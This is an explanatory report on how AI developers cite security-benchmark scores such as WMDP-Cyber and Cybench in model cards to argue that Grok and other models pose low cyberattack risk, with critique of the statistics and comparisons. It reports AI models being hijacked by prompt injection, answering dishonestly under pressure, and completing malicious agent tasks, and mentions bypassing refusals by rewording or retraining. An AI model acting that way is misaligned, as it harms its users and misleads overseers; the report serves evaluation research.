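# Security-knowledge test scores as safety reassurance in AI model cards

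## What model cards are and what security-knowledge tests measure

A model card is a document in which a developer describes an AI model's uses, test results and risks. Some companies call it a "system card". Cards for large language models often cover cyberattacks, since a model that can write and repair software might also help someone break into it. The developer may report a score on a security-knowledge test, a set of written questions about computer security that the model answers without attacking any system. xAI, Amazon and Meta have each published security test results for a model and concluded that it adds little risk, in some cases based on a knowledge score and in others on results reported alongside it. How much readers should trust such a conclusion depends on what the tests measure.

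Model cards predate the worry about cyberattacks. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a one- to two-page record with sections on the model's details, intended use, evaluation data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. Their two sample cards covered a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments, and their main concern was that a model might work worse for some groups of people than for others. They expected the cards to be read by engineers choosing a model, organizations deciding whether to adopt one, policymakers, and people affected by the model's outputs. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) relays a concern that cards may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted every card to name the developer, partly so that readers could spot conflicts of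 interest. This matters for safety claims because the company that writes the card usually profits from the release.

### How a threshold turns a test result into a decision

Developers now also use model cards to justify releasing a model, a purpose the 2018 proposal did not include. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework*, call their report a "system-card-style disclosure" and use it to compare an Amazon model with the company's release thresholds. A capability threshold is a dangerous level of ability, described in advance, at which a developer says it will add protections or withhold a model. The developer tests the model and, if it judges that the model has not reached the threshold, releases it with the ordinary protections.

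Amazon's threshold for cyberattacks is the ability to enable a non-expert to find and exploit high-value vulnerabilities beyond what existing public tools and research allow. This is a threshold of uplift, meaning how much better people do a harmful task with the model than without it. A written test instead measures the percentage of questions the model answers correctly, so someone at the company has to decide what a given score implies about how much the model would help a non-expert. That inference makes up most of the argument in a card.

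Companies also set thresholds for things other than ability. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) limits what a deployed model gives out by requiring that it answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The framework sets no such number for cyberattacks. For those, xAI relies on its basic policy of refusing clearly criminal requests, citing outside assessments that placed its models below a human professional on realistic offensive tasks. xAI therefore bases the amount of protection it adds on measured ability, so an underestimate of ability would leave the model with too little protection.

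### WMDP-Cyber

WMDP-Cyber has the closest connection to misuse of the knowledge tests in common use. It is the cybersecurity part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which also covers biology and chemistry. Li, Pan and colleagues built the benchmark (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024) to measure hazardous knowledge and to give researchers a target for "unlearning", which is training that removes one body of knowledge from a model and keeps the rest. Unlearning researchers aim for a lower score, and they still use the benchmark this way, as in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

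Sources give different question counts because the benchmark shrank. The first release had 4,157 questions, 2,225 of them on cybersecurity. The version that Li and colleagues published in conference proceedings later in 2024 has 3,668. Krishna and colleagues count 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry, which leaves 1,987 on cybersecurity.

To write the questions, academics and technical consultants worked out how a model might help an attacker at each stage of a cyberattack, and then what the attacker would need to know at that stage. The questions in the first release were divided as follows.

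| Stage | What the questions cover | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | General concepts | 295 |
| Reconnaissance | Gathering information about a target | 21 |
| Weaponization and vulnerability discovery | Reading source and assembly code, interpreting network packets and files, uses of well-known tools | 1,455 |
| Exploitation | Common frameworks for launching exploits | 272 |
| Post-exploitation | Tools for keeping control of a compromised machine | 182 |

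About two thirds of the questions cover the weaponization stage. Li and colleagues emphasized this stage because finding a flaw in a valuable target and writing an exploit for it is often the hardest part of an attack and can take years. The 21 reconnaissance questions hardly affect the score.

At least two experts from different organizations checked each question. The team deleted questions that specialists flagged as sensitive, and outside lawyers helped it review the set against US export controls. The biology and chemistry questions went through another round of cross-checking, but the cybersecurity questions did not, because most of the specialists' concerns were about the other two fields. The team wanted the questions to cover moderately hazardous knowledge. It gives the fact that ransomware is a type of malware as an example of harmless general knowledge, and how to attack a power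 grid as an example of knowledge too dangerous to publish. Reverse engineering (working out how a program operates from its compiled form) falls between the two.

WMDP has "proxy" in its name because its questions cover precursors, neighbors and components of dangerous knowledge but leave out the dangerous knowledge itself. For biology, Li and colleagues checked that the proxy tracks the dangerous knowledge. They had set aside 122 questions as too sensitive to release, and two models scored about as well on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. They describe no equivalent check for cybersecurity. The link between a WMDP-Cyber score and more dangerous security knowledge therefore rests on the question writers' judgment, which may well be good, rather than on a measurement.

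A harmless question of the same type, written for illustration, might run:

> A network capture shows a TCP packet with only the SYN flag set. What is the sender most likely doing?
>
> A. Closing a connection
> B. Opening a connection
> C. Confirming receipt of data
> D. Encrypting a message

The answer is B. TCP is the protocol that carries most web traffic, and a SYN packet is the first step in setting up a connection. A model has to recall one fact from any networking textbook, or recognize it among four options. It does not have to capture the traffic, pick this packet out of thousands, work out what the connection reveals about the target, choose a next step, or recover when that step fails. Many real WMDP-Cyber questions are much harder, especially those on assembly code, but they too present a problem that a person has already isolated and include the right answer among the options.

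With four options, a model that picks at random scores 25% on average, and a score means little until the reader allows for this guessing level. If a model has the answer to a fraction p of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, its expected score is s = p + (1 − p)/4, so p = (s − 0.25)/0.75. In the original paper, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 51.8%, which by this formula corresponds to having the answer to about 36% of the questions. Chance variation is small over 1,987 questions, and a model that guessed on all of them would score between roughly 23% and 27% about 95% of the time.

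A model with no security knowledge but a good sense of how people write tests could probably score above the 25% expected from random guessing. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) includes a small analysis of WMDP-Cyber questions on which a model's accuracy rose again under attack after unlearning. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of 21 such questions, compared with 14% of the 7 others examined. The wording of some questions also gave away the answer. For example, one question is about the purpose of the "-max_len" flag in LibFuzzer, a tool that feeds a program unusual inputs to make it crash, and the answer is that the flag sets the maximum length of an input. Twenty-eight questions are too few to establish how common such clues are.

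Li and colleagues, who created the WMDP benchmark, wrote that models with a low score "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use", while models with a high score are "not necessarily unsafe", since they may be unable to combine what they know into a working sequence of steps. They suggested that a score above some threshold could flag a model for fuller testing, such as attempts by human experts to misuse it, but they did not propose a low score as a reason to stop testing. They also warned that relying on WMDP alone after unlearning could give a "false sense of model safety", because multiple-choice questions may miss hazards that appear only when a model carries out a whole task.

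### CyberMetric, CTIBench and SECURE

*CyberMetric* (Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues, 2024), another knowledge test that matters for these cards, used GPT-3.5 to write 10,000 four-option questions from standards, books and research papers. The questions cover subjects from cryptography and penetration testing to compliance and disaster recovery. Experts fully validated only the 80-question and 500-question subsets, so *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) used the 500-question one. On the 80-question subset, people with security experience averaged about 72%, beginners averaged about 47%, and GPT-4o scored 96%.

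*CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) covers threat intelligence, the work of collecting and interpreting information on attackers. It combines 2,500 multiple-choice questions with four practical tasks: tracing a vulnerability to its underlying weakness, rating its severity, identifying the attack techniques in a report, and naming the group behind an attack. Asking models to reason before they answered did not consistently raise their multiple-choice scores, and the researchers suspect that this part mostly tests memorization. A "CTIBench score" is ambiguous unless the developer names the part it comes from.

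*SECURE* (Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, 2024) was built to test whether people could trust a model as a security adviser for industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and utilities. Two of its six datasets, MAET and CWET, are multiple choice and cover attack techniques and software weaknesses. In one sample question, the model must pick the technique that restricting registry permissions addresses, and the answer is "Unauthorized Registry Modifications". In another dataset, KCV, the model reads a description of a vulnerability and marks statements about it true or false, so guessing would score about 50%, and the task tests reading comprehension more than recall.

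All three tests measure how useful or knowledgeable a model would be in security work, and their makers consider a high score a good result. Questions on compliance rules or severity ratings are only loosely related to attacks. A model could gain several points on CyberMetric by learning more about disaster recovery without putting anyone in more danger.

### Hands-on tasks

In a hands-on task, the model must do something to a computer system, such as find or exploit a flaw. The usual form is the capture-the-flag puzzle, in which the designer hides a string of characters, the "flag", behind a security weakness, and the solver proves success by recovering it. Guessing doesn't help because there are no answer options to choose from. *Cybench* (2024), by Stanford researchers, collects 40 such puzzles from four professional-level competitions. The model works as an agent, issuing commands, reading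 the output, writing and running code, and trying again until it submits a flag or runs out of attempts.

Human teams had already attempted the puzzles in competitions, so their solving times show how difficult each one is. When the researchers tested eight models in 2024, the models that solved any tasks without hints solved only those that had taken human teams up to 11 minutes. These times make a Cybench result easier to interpret than a percentage on a quiz. But Cybench has 40 tasks, so each is worth 2.5 percentage points, and a difference of one or two tasks between models may be luck. Solving a puzzle also differs from carrying out an attack, because the solver knows that a flaw exists and that somebody has found it before.

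Alam and colleagues describe Meta's CyberSecEval as an evaluation of how prone models are to generate insecure code. The wider CyberSecEval family also tests exploitation and compliance with harmful requests. Writers often list CyberSecEval alongside the knowledge tests, but most of it is not multiple choice, and its results are not scores for security knowledge.

### Elicitation and safeguards

Two equally capable models can get different scores because their testers worked differently. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through tools, prompts, repeated attempts or further training. In *Cybench*, the researchers ran the two strongest models in four software setups, one of which added web search, and could also break a puzzle into guided subtasks. Attackers with time and motivation will try such methods too, so a result from a single plain setup may understate what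 the model can do for them.

Elicitation probably matters less for written questions, but it still matters. Krishna and colleagues ran their model at low, medium and high levels of reasoning and reported the best result on each knowledge test. Tihanyi and colleagues found that the same model's score could vary by 3 or 4 points between runs, as much as many of the gaps between a model and its successor.

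Safeguards stop a deployed model from giving harmful help. xAI lists three: training the model to decline harmful requests, high-priority instructions in the system prompt (text that the developer places ahead of the user's), and filters on inputs and outputs. If testers leave these on, the score depends on both the model's ability and its willingness to answer. Suppose a model would answer 80% of the questions correctly but declines a quarter of them at random. If refusals count as wrong answers, it scores 0.75 × 80%, or 60%, the same as a less knowledgeable model that answers every question and gets 60% right.

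Whether refusals can lower a score depends on the scoring method. Li and colleagues took whichever letter from A to D the model rated most probable, so the model could neither refuse nor reason before answering. In Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a ready-made version of the test from the UK AI Security Institute, the model writes out its answer and the software calculates the share of correct answers, so a refusal counts as wrong. With this method, a score well below the guessing level is a warning sign. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, a small model in the CyberMetric study, got about 5% on all four sizes of the test, whereas guessing would have given it about 25%. A more likely cause than ignorance is that the scoring could not read the format of its replies, and refusals would have the same effect.

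Testing a model with its safeguards on is a reasonable way to measure what an ordinary user can get from the product. It is the wrong method for an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it cannot cause the harm even without safeguards. Users can sometimes get past a model's refusals by rewording their prompts, and anyone who can download a model's weights can retrain it not to refuse. A developer that makes an inability argument therefore needs a score that safeguards have not lowered.

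## Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast: weaker than Grok 4, so low risk

In August and September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released two faster relatives of its leading model, Grok 4. In the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) and the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI judges each new model's risk largely by comparing its scores with Grok 4's. Both models scored well above the 25% expected from guessing on WMDP-Cyber, with Grok Code Fast 1 answering 62.1% of the questions correctly and Grok 4 Fast 81.4%. The reassurance therefore depends on how fair the comparison is and how much xAI knew about the risk from Grok 4.

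### Grok 4 as the reference model

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety tests, as Fortune (2025) reported at the time. Results appeared in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which carries the date August 20. With its safeguards removed, Grok 4 scored 0.79 on WMDP-Cyber and 0.43 on Cybench, which corresponds to 17 of the 40 capture-the-flag tasks. xAI called its security knowledge and exploitation skills "a significant step up from prior models". It also told readers that a high score on its dual-use tests shows "greater capability to enable weapons development, not necessarily increased risk".

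Since the scores were high, xAI needed another reason to call the hacking risk low. As in its framework, it said third-party testing showed that Grok 4's ability to carry out a cyberattack from start to finish remained "below the level of a human professional", so the basic refusal policy was enough. It added filters for biological and chemical weapons, where it considered the model stronger.

The card does not include the testers' names, their tasks or their results. xAI gave slightly more detail in a company survey, which the advocacy group behind Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarized. According to xAI's answers, outside evaluators had access to a version without refusal training or filters, the longest access lasted more than five weeks, and evaluators could publish after a company review. Those are good conditions for a test, but xAI again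 named nobody. Google DeepMind withheld its testers' names too. OpenAI, by contrast, named Pattern Labs as the firm that tested GPT-5 on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), which the company produced with the same firm, describes tests ranging from single puzzles to simulated networks. For Grok 4, readers have only the verdict. (In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) the company again mentions unnamed evaluators, this time for testing the refusal policy.)

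The verdict also doesn't cover how much Grok 4 would help a beginner, which a reader probably wants to know. A model can help a beginner a great deal even if it is worse at hacking than a professional, and xAI reported no test of Grok 4's uplift.

### The argument for Grok Code Fast 1

xAI's card for Grok Code Fast 1 is dated six days after the Grok 4 card. The model is designed to write software inside an "agentic harness", a program that passes information between the model, the user and tools such as a file editor or a code runner. The table gives the dual-use scores for Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast, with Grok 4's converted to percentages.

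| Test | Grok 4 (API) | Grok Code Fast 1 | Grok 4 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | 79 | 62.1 | 81.4 |
| Cybench, without hints | 43 | 22.5 | 30.0 |
| WMDP biology | 87 | 72.0 | 85.2 |
| WMDP chemistry | 83 | 52.7 | 77.5 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60 | 28.7 | 54.5 |
| BioLP-Bench (errors in lab protocols) | 47 | 19.9 | 39.0 |

xAI wrote that Grok Code Fast 1 "has weaker dual-use capabilities than Grok 4", and continued: "Therefore, we believe that Grok Code Fast 1 overall presents a low risk". The sentence covers both malicious use and loss of control. xAI had mentioned its safety training just before, so the comparison is not its only support, but it is the part that the test scores supply. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

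1. Grok 4 presents a low risk.
2. Grok Code Fast 1 is weaker than Grok 4 on every dual-use test that xAI ran on it.
3. Nothing else about Grok Code Fast 1 makes it more dangerous than Grok 4.
4. Therefore, Grok Code Fast 1 presents a low risk.

Later in the card, xAI also concluded from the same comparison that the model "does not meaningfully change the risk landscape". This is easier to defend than "low risk", because a weaker model gives little that is new to attackers who can already use Grok 4, even if Grok 4 is dangerous. "Low risk" is a claim about the model itself, and it is at most as well supported as the claim that Grok 4 is low risk, which rests on the unnamed testers' verdict and on Grok 4's safeguards.

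The scores support the claim that Grok Code Fast 1 is weaker than Grok 4. After correction for guessing, it could answer about 49% of the WMDP-Cyber questions, compared with about 72% for Grok 4. But Li and colleagues were not describing a model that can answer half the questions when they wrote that low scorers probably lack the knowledge to help an attacker. Its score is about ten points above the one they reported for GPT-4, although they used an earlier version of the question set and xAI may have scored the answers differently.

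xAI also measured less than it had for Grok 4. The Grok 4 card counts persuasion among the dual-use capabilities, and xAI tested it with a game in which one model tries to trick another into saying a codeword. It skipped that test for Grok Code Fast 1. Persuasion is relevant to cyberattacks because many of them begin with a message that talks somebody into giving up a password.

### Differences between the two test set-ups

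xAI removed safeguards from both models before the dual-use tests, so refusals should not explain the gap. Other conditions differed. xAI ran all of Grok Code Fast 1's dual-use tests in an agentic harness because it expected tools, "particularly search", to raise the scores. The Grok 4 card mentions a harness only for Cybench, and the cybersecurity scores in it are for the API version of the model.

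If tools help, this difference favored Grok Code Fast 1, which still scored lower. The true gap in knowledge may then be wider than 17 points, which would strengthen xAI's conclusion. But in the *Cybench* experiments, web search or a fuller terminal improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance and worsened GPT-4o's. A poorly suited harness could likewise have lowered Grok Code Fast 1's scores. xAI could have settled the question by running both models in the same harness.

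A smaller concern is that xAI ran the dual-use tests on a "near-release checkpoint", a copy of the model saved shortly before training ended, but ran the refusal and honesty tests on the final model. The last stretch of training probably changed little, but the card doesn't describe it.

### What a coding model could do that the tests miss

The weakest part of the argument is its unstated premise that nothing else makes the new model more dangerous. Some of the evidence against that premise comes from xAI's own card. AgentDojo tests whether an attacker can divert an agent from its assigned task to a malicious one, such as sending out private data. The attacks succeeded 26.9% of the time against Grok Code Fast 1, compared with 2% against Grok 4. xAI nevertheless wrote that it saw "robustness to prompt injections with the mitigation".

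This is a security risk in its own right for a coding agent, which reads files and web pages written by strangers, often on a machine that holds passwords and unpublished code. An attacker can hide instructions in that material, and the attack works if the model obeys them, even if it has little security knowledge. Neither WMDP-Cyber nor Cybench measures whether a model obeys such instructions, so a model could score lower on both while becoming easier to hijack.

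Grok Code Fast 1 also gave dishonest answers more often than Grok 4 (71.9% of the time, compared with 43%) on MASK, a set of questions that pressure a model to contradict its own beliefs. xAI acknowledged the increase and argued that it mattered little in a model meant for coding, which may be reasonable for ordinary use. But xAI also used the comparison with Grok 4 to argue that the risk of loss of control was low, and on honesty that comparison counts against the new model.

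The scores also don't measure speed. xAI described Grok Code Fast 1 as "fast and efficient", and a fast model lets an attacker make more attempts in the same time. A model that solves a puzzle in one attempt out of ten has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). xAI did not state how many attempts its Cybench figures allow. More attempts don't help with a puzzle the model can never solve, so speed narrows the gap with Grok 4 by an unknown amount and may not close it.

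### Grok 4 Fast and the sampling error

Grok 4 Fast is a general-purpose model that xAI built to come close to Grok 4 at lower cost. xAI reported that, overall, the model "approaches but remains below the dual-use capabilities of Grok 4", and left its assessment of the risk from autonomous hacking unchanged. Grok 4 Fast scored lower than Grok 4 on all four biology and chemistry tests. Of the two cybersecurity tests, it scored about 13 points lower on Cybench but 2.4 points higher on WMDP-Cyber.

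Whether these gaps mean anything depends on the sampling error, which is how far a score would typically move if the testers had drawn a different set of equally good questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula. For a share s of correct answers on n questions, the standard error is

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n).

Grok 4's standard error on WMDP-Cyber is √(0.79 × 0.21/1,987), or about 0.9 percentage points, if xAI used all 1,987 questions. On Cybench it is √(0.425 × 0.575/40), or about 7.8 points. If two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores would be √(SE₁² + SE₂²). Researchers usually require a gap of at least about twice its standard error to rule out chance.

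However, this formula overstates the uncertainty in the gap, because the models answered the same questions. A question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, so an unusually easy or hard set of questions moves both scores in the same direction, and the effect partly cancels out in the gap. The exact correction requires each model's result on each question, and xAI published only totals. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb, based on more than a hundred thousand pairs of models, that the standard error of the gap is usually about the same as that of one model's score. The table uses both methods.

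| Compared with Grok 4 | Gap in points | SE, separate questions | SE, shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1, WMDP-Cyber | −16.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Grok 4 Fast, WMDP-Cyber | +2.4 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Grok Code Fast 1, Cybench | −20.0 (8 tasks) | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| Grok 4 Fast, Cybench | −12.5 (5 tasks) | 10.7 | 7.8 |

Grok Code Fast 1 clearly scored lower than Grok 4 on the knowledge test, by more than ten times the standard error under either the cautious formula or Wang's rule. Grok 4 Fast's higher score probably reflects a real difference too. Its gap from Grok 4 is 1.9 times the standard error by the cautious formula and about 2.6 times by Wang's rule. However, xAI rounded Grok 4's score to two digits, so the true gap could be from 1.9 to 2.9 points. A small change in the prompt or in how the software extracts the answers could also move a score by that much.

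The Cybench gaps are much less certain, and the table probably understates that uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows with simulated data that the simple formula understates uncertainty on small tests, and it recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. The 95% Wilson intervals all overlap, at 29% to 58% for Grok 4, 18% to 45% for Grok 4 Fast and 12% to 38% for Grok Code Fast 1.

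The pattern most favorable to xAI's claim is that Grok 4 solved every shared task that Grok 4 Fast solved, plus five others. If the models were equally able, each of those five tasks would be equally likely to favor either model, and all five would favor the same one 6.25% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). This misses the usual 5% standard, and any other pattern with the same totals would be weaker evidence, so the five-task gap cannot show that Grok 4 Fast is worse at hacking. The same calculation for Grok Code Fast 1's eight-task gap gives 0.8% in the most favorable case. The figure stays below 5% if that model solved one or two tasks that Grok 4 missed, but rises to 5.7% if it solved three. A list of the tasks each model solved would show which case applies, and would take up a few lines in a model card.

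The cybersecurity scores support the claim that Grok 4 Fast is roughly as capable as Grok 4, but they don't establish that it is weaker. Rough equality was enough for xAI to leave its hacking assessment unchanged. Grok 4 Fast was also no easier to misuse in xAI's tests. Its hijacking rate was 0%, and it completed 8% of malicious agent tasks, against 14% for Grok 4. The comparison with Grok 4 therefore supports xAI's assessment better here than it does for Grok Code Fast 1, even though the capability gap is smaller. But xAI's assessment of both models depends on the outside testers having been right about Grok 4.

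### When comparison with an earlier model is good evidence

Comparing a new model with an earlier one makes sense when the earlier one was tested thoroughly. Weeks of expert attacks on simulated networks are expensive, and a developer that releases a new variant every month can hardly repeat them each time. Two automated benchmarks cost little, and they only have to detect whether the new model is stronger than the old one, not measure how dangerous it is. WMDP-Cyber has nearly 2,000 questions, so it can detect a difference of two or three points. Cybench is closer to real hacking but can miss a difference of 15 points.

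Knowledge tests and hacking tests can rank models differently, so relying on the knowledge test alone would be a mistake. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a new coding model with three open-weight models, which anyone can download. Of the four, Llama 4 Maverick had the highest WMDP-Cyber score (70.5%) and solved the fewest Cybench tasks (7). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the lowest knowledge score (61.4%) and solved the most tasks (11). A difference of four tasks out of 40 may be luck, but Maverick showed no visible advantage in hacking despite scoring nine points higher on knowledge.

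Meta's report also makes xAI's argument more fully. Meta's model scored 63.6% on WMDP-Cyber and solved 10 Cybench tasks, and Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add meaningfully to the risk from models already available. Meta ran all four models itself, giving each ten attempts per task and the same two tools. In two more hands-on tests, none of the models fully compromised any of ten practice machines, and they solved only one or two of twelve exploitation tasks. Meta also published the limitations of its testing, including that better tools might reveal more ability and that it had not retrained the model for malicious use, which is a serious gap for a model with downloadable weights. Still, a reader can see what Meta compared and where the comparison might fail.

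The European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI developers allows this kind of argument under certain conditions. According to the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it foresees no materially different way the harm could occur, if the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks are all lower or equal within a negligible margin of error, and if no known difference in capabilities, behavior or safeguards would materially raise the risk. The developer must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error. xAI announced on July 31, 2025 that it would sign this part of the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), but it did not invoke the provision in either card.

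By those conditions, Grok Code Fast 1 does well on the scores but poorly on the rest, since hijacking succeeded about 13 times as often as with Grok 4. Grok 4 Fast's safeguards held up, but its WMDP-Cyber score is higher than the reference model's, so xAI would have to argue that the increase is too small to matter. The code allows that argument, and it would probably succeed on these numbers.

Under the code, a reference model can also lose its status, and the developer then has six months to find another or carry out a full assessment. This rule is useful because a verdict like "below the level of a human professional" depends on the tests and tools of its time. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the industry was already redesigning its measurements, and the testing lab Irregular had released a benchmark that requires models to run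 code on remote machines and reach restricted networks.

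## Grok 4.1 to Grok 4.6: high scores and the question of a threshold

Later versions of Grok scored higher on WMDP-Cyber, and in April 2026 Grok 4.20 answered 91% of the questions correctly. That score is too high to support a claim that the model knows little about computer security, and xAI made no such claim. It gave other reasons for limited concern about cyberattacks, which changed from one card to the next. The table lists them for the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). xAI published the last two under the name SpaceXAI, after it became part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

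| Model | WMDP-Cyber (%) | Hands-on results (%) | Reason for limited concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | 84 | Cybench 39 | Below human level on Cybench |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 91 | Cybench 53 | Not beyond the current frontier on Cybench |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | 83.2 | CyberGym 80.4 | Most useful to defenders |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 90.1 | CyberGym 79.7, CVE-Bench 39.8 | Most useful to defenders |

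Neither the July 14 version of the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* nor the July 20 revision includes the model's 83.2% score. SpaceXAI published it in August, as the comparison figure for Grok 4.6. The score fell about eight points from Grok 4.20 to Grok 4.5, which is too much to be sampling error. Grok 4.5 was the first model of a new family and may have had less security knowledge, or the company may have changed how it ran the test. SpaceXAI did not discuss the difference.

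### Scores near the ceiling

Corrected for guessing, a score of 90.1% means that Grok 4.6 had the answer to about 87% of the questions. If SpaceXAI used all 1,987, it got roughly 200 wrong. Some of those questions may be faulty, since the cybersecurity set went through less checking than the others. If 3% of the answers in the key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 97%, and Grok 4.6 could gain only about seven more points.

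A successor could therefore become much better at hacking while its score on this test hardly changed. A high score can still show that a model knows too much about security for ignorance to be a reason to consider it safe. Li and colleagues suggested using a high score as a trigger for fuller testing, and all four models would exceed almost any threshold.

### Grok 4.1 and the missing human baseline

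Between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, the WMDP-Cyber score rose from 79% to 84% while the Cybench score fell from 43% to 39%. xAI based its conclusion on Cybench. It wrote that Grok 4.1 performed about as well as other frontier models but "substantially below the level of human cybersecurity experiments", presumably meaning "experts".

xAI gave no human score to support this. Its results table has a column for human baselines, with a figure for each of the seven biology and chemistry tests and a dash for WMDP-Cyber and Cybench. Outside testers may have been the source. In its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published in August, xAI cited third-party tests that placed its "current models" below a human professional. It repeated the sentence word for word in December, after releasing Grok 4.1, without saying whether anyone had tested the newer model.

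The missing human baseline for WMDP's cybersecurity questions matters because xAI acted on the baselines it had for biology and chemistry. Grok 4.1 scored 87% on the biology questions, against a human baseline of 61%, and 84% on the chemistry questions, against 43%. xAI said it had added input filters for restricted biological and chemical knowledge "in response to these results". Grok 4.1 also scored 84% on the cybersecurity questions. That might be far above what security professionals would get, but nobody can tell without a baseline, and xAI took no comparable step in response.

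Such a human baseline is not hard to get. Tihanyi and colleagues collected CyberMetric scores from people with and without security experience. Cybench comes with the times human teams needed to solve its tasks, so xAI could have reported the times for the hardest tasks Grok 4.1 solved. A baseline would have let readers check the word "substantially", though it would have had weaknesses, and xAI warned that the biology baselines probably understate how well specialists do in their own area.

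### Grok 4.20 and the current frontier

Five months later, xAI dropped the comparison with people. It wrote that Grok 4.20 "does not exceed the current frontier of capabilities" on Cybench, and concluded that the model did not substantially increase cybersecurity risk. The results table lists the model's 91% score on WMDP-Cyber, but the cybersecurity section covers only Cybench. xAI did not comment on the 12-point gain in WMDP-Cyber since Grok 4.

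Meta made the same argument for its coding model, and it is a good one if attackers can already use an equally capable model. But Meta named the rival models and published their scores, and xAI did neither. The only other model in xAI's table is Grok 4, which solved about four fewer of the 40 Cybench tasks.

It also matters whether the public can use the frontier model. In the same month, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the UK AI Security Institute ranked OpenAI's new GPT-5.5 as the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. It could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos, which had not been released, appeared to be similar or slightly better. Anthropic had also tried to reduce the hacking ability of Opus 4.7, which it did release, as Bathgate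 reported in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*. xAI did not define "the current frontier". If the term includes unreleased models like Mythos, a new model could stay below the frontier and still be more useful to attackers than anything they could get before.

Safeguards affect the comparison too, because attackers can pick whichever capable model refuses least. A model with ordinary frontier ability therefore still adds something for attackers if its refusals are weaker. Grok 4.20 complied with 30% of the requests in AgentHarm, which asks an agent to carry out openly malicious tasks, compared with 14% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1. xAI also reported that Grok 4.20 had become more vulnerable to system prompts that encourage misuse, with a violation rate of 32% in that part of its audit, twice Grok 4's.

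The Cybench score may not represent the strongest form of the product, either. Users can run Grok 4.20 as a single agent or as several agents working together, but xAI tested hacking only with the single agent. It reported no results showing whether several agents would do better on these puzzles.

Even with these gaps filled, the argument would not establish a level at which a developer should add protection. If every developer releases models that match the frontier without passing it, each can truthfully claim to add little, although attackers gain access to more capable models every time the frontier moves. The argument also stops working for a company that reaches the front. In *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), SpaceXAI advertised "frontier intelligence" on several coding and knowledge-work benchmarks, and it did not use the argument for that model.

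### Better hands-on tests, and a claim about defenders

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on July 8, 2026. Forkast criticized the company for releasing it without a model card or any safety benchmarks. The card followed six days later, and its hacking tests were harder than the earlier ones.

In CyberGym, an agent has to reproduce crashes and build working exploits for known software vulnerabilities. For Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI added CVE-Bench, in which the agent attacks real flaws in web applications inside sandboxed copies of the services. It ran both without safeguards, as xAI had done in its earlier capability tests, because safeguards would "mask the model's full capability". It measured refusals separately. It also gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 and wrote that they had corroborated its internal cyber results. This is stronger evidence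 than a quiz and 40 puzzles, although SpaceXAI did not name the evaluators or describe their tests.

The scores may still understate the model's ability. SpaceXAI ran Grok 4.6 at "high" thinking effort in every cybersecurity test, although it also has a higher setting, "xhigh". Moving to "xhigh" raised its score on an electrical engineering benchmark from 53% to 60%, but added only about one point on a coding benchmark. The effect on hacking is therefore hard to guess. The rivals' CyberGym results come from runs at "max" or "xhigh".

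In both cards, SpaceXAI described the hacking-related capabilities as "most useful to defenders", more for finding and fixing vulnerabilities than for carrying out whole attacks. It added that Grok 4.6's gains over Grok 4.5 were concentrated in defensive work. The scores partly support the second claim. SecureCodeReview, an internal test of repairing insecure code, rose from 49.4% to 58.7%, a larger gain than on CVE-Bench (35.2% to 39.8%) or CyberGym (79.0% to 79.7%).

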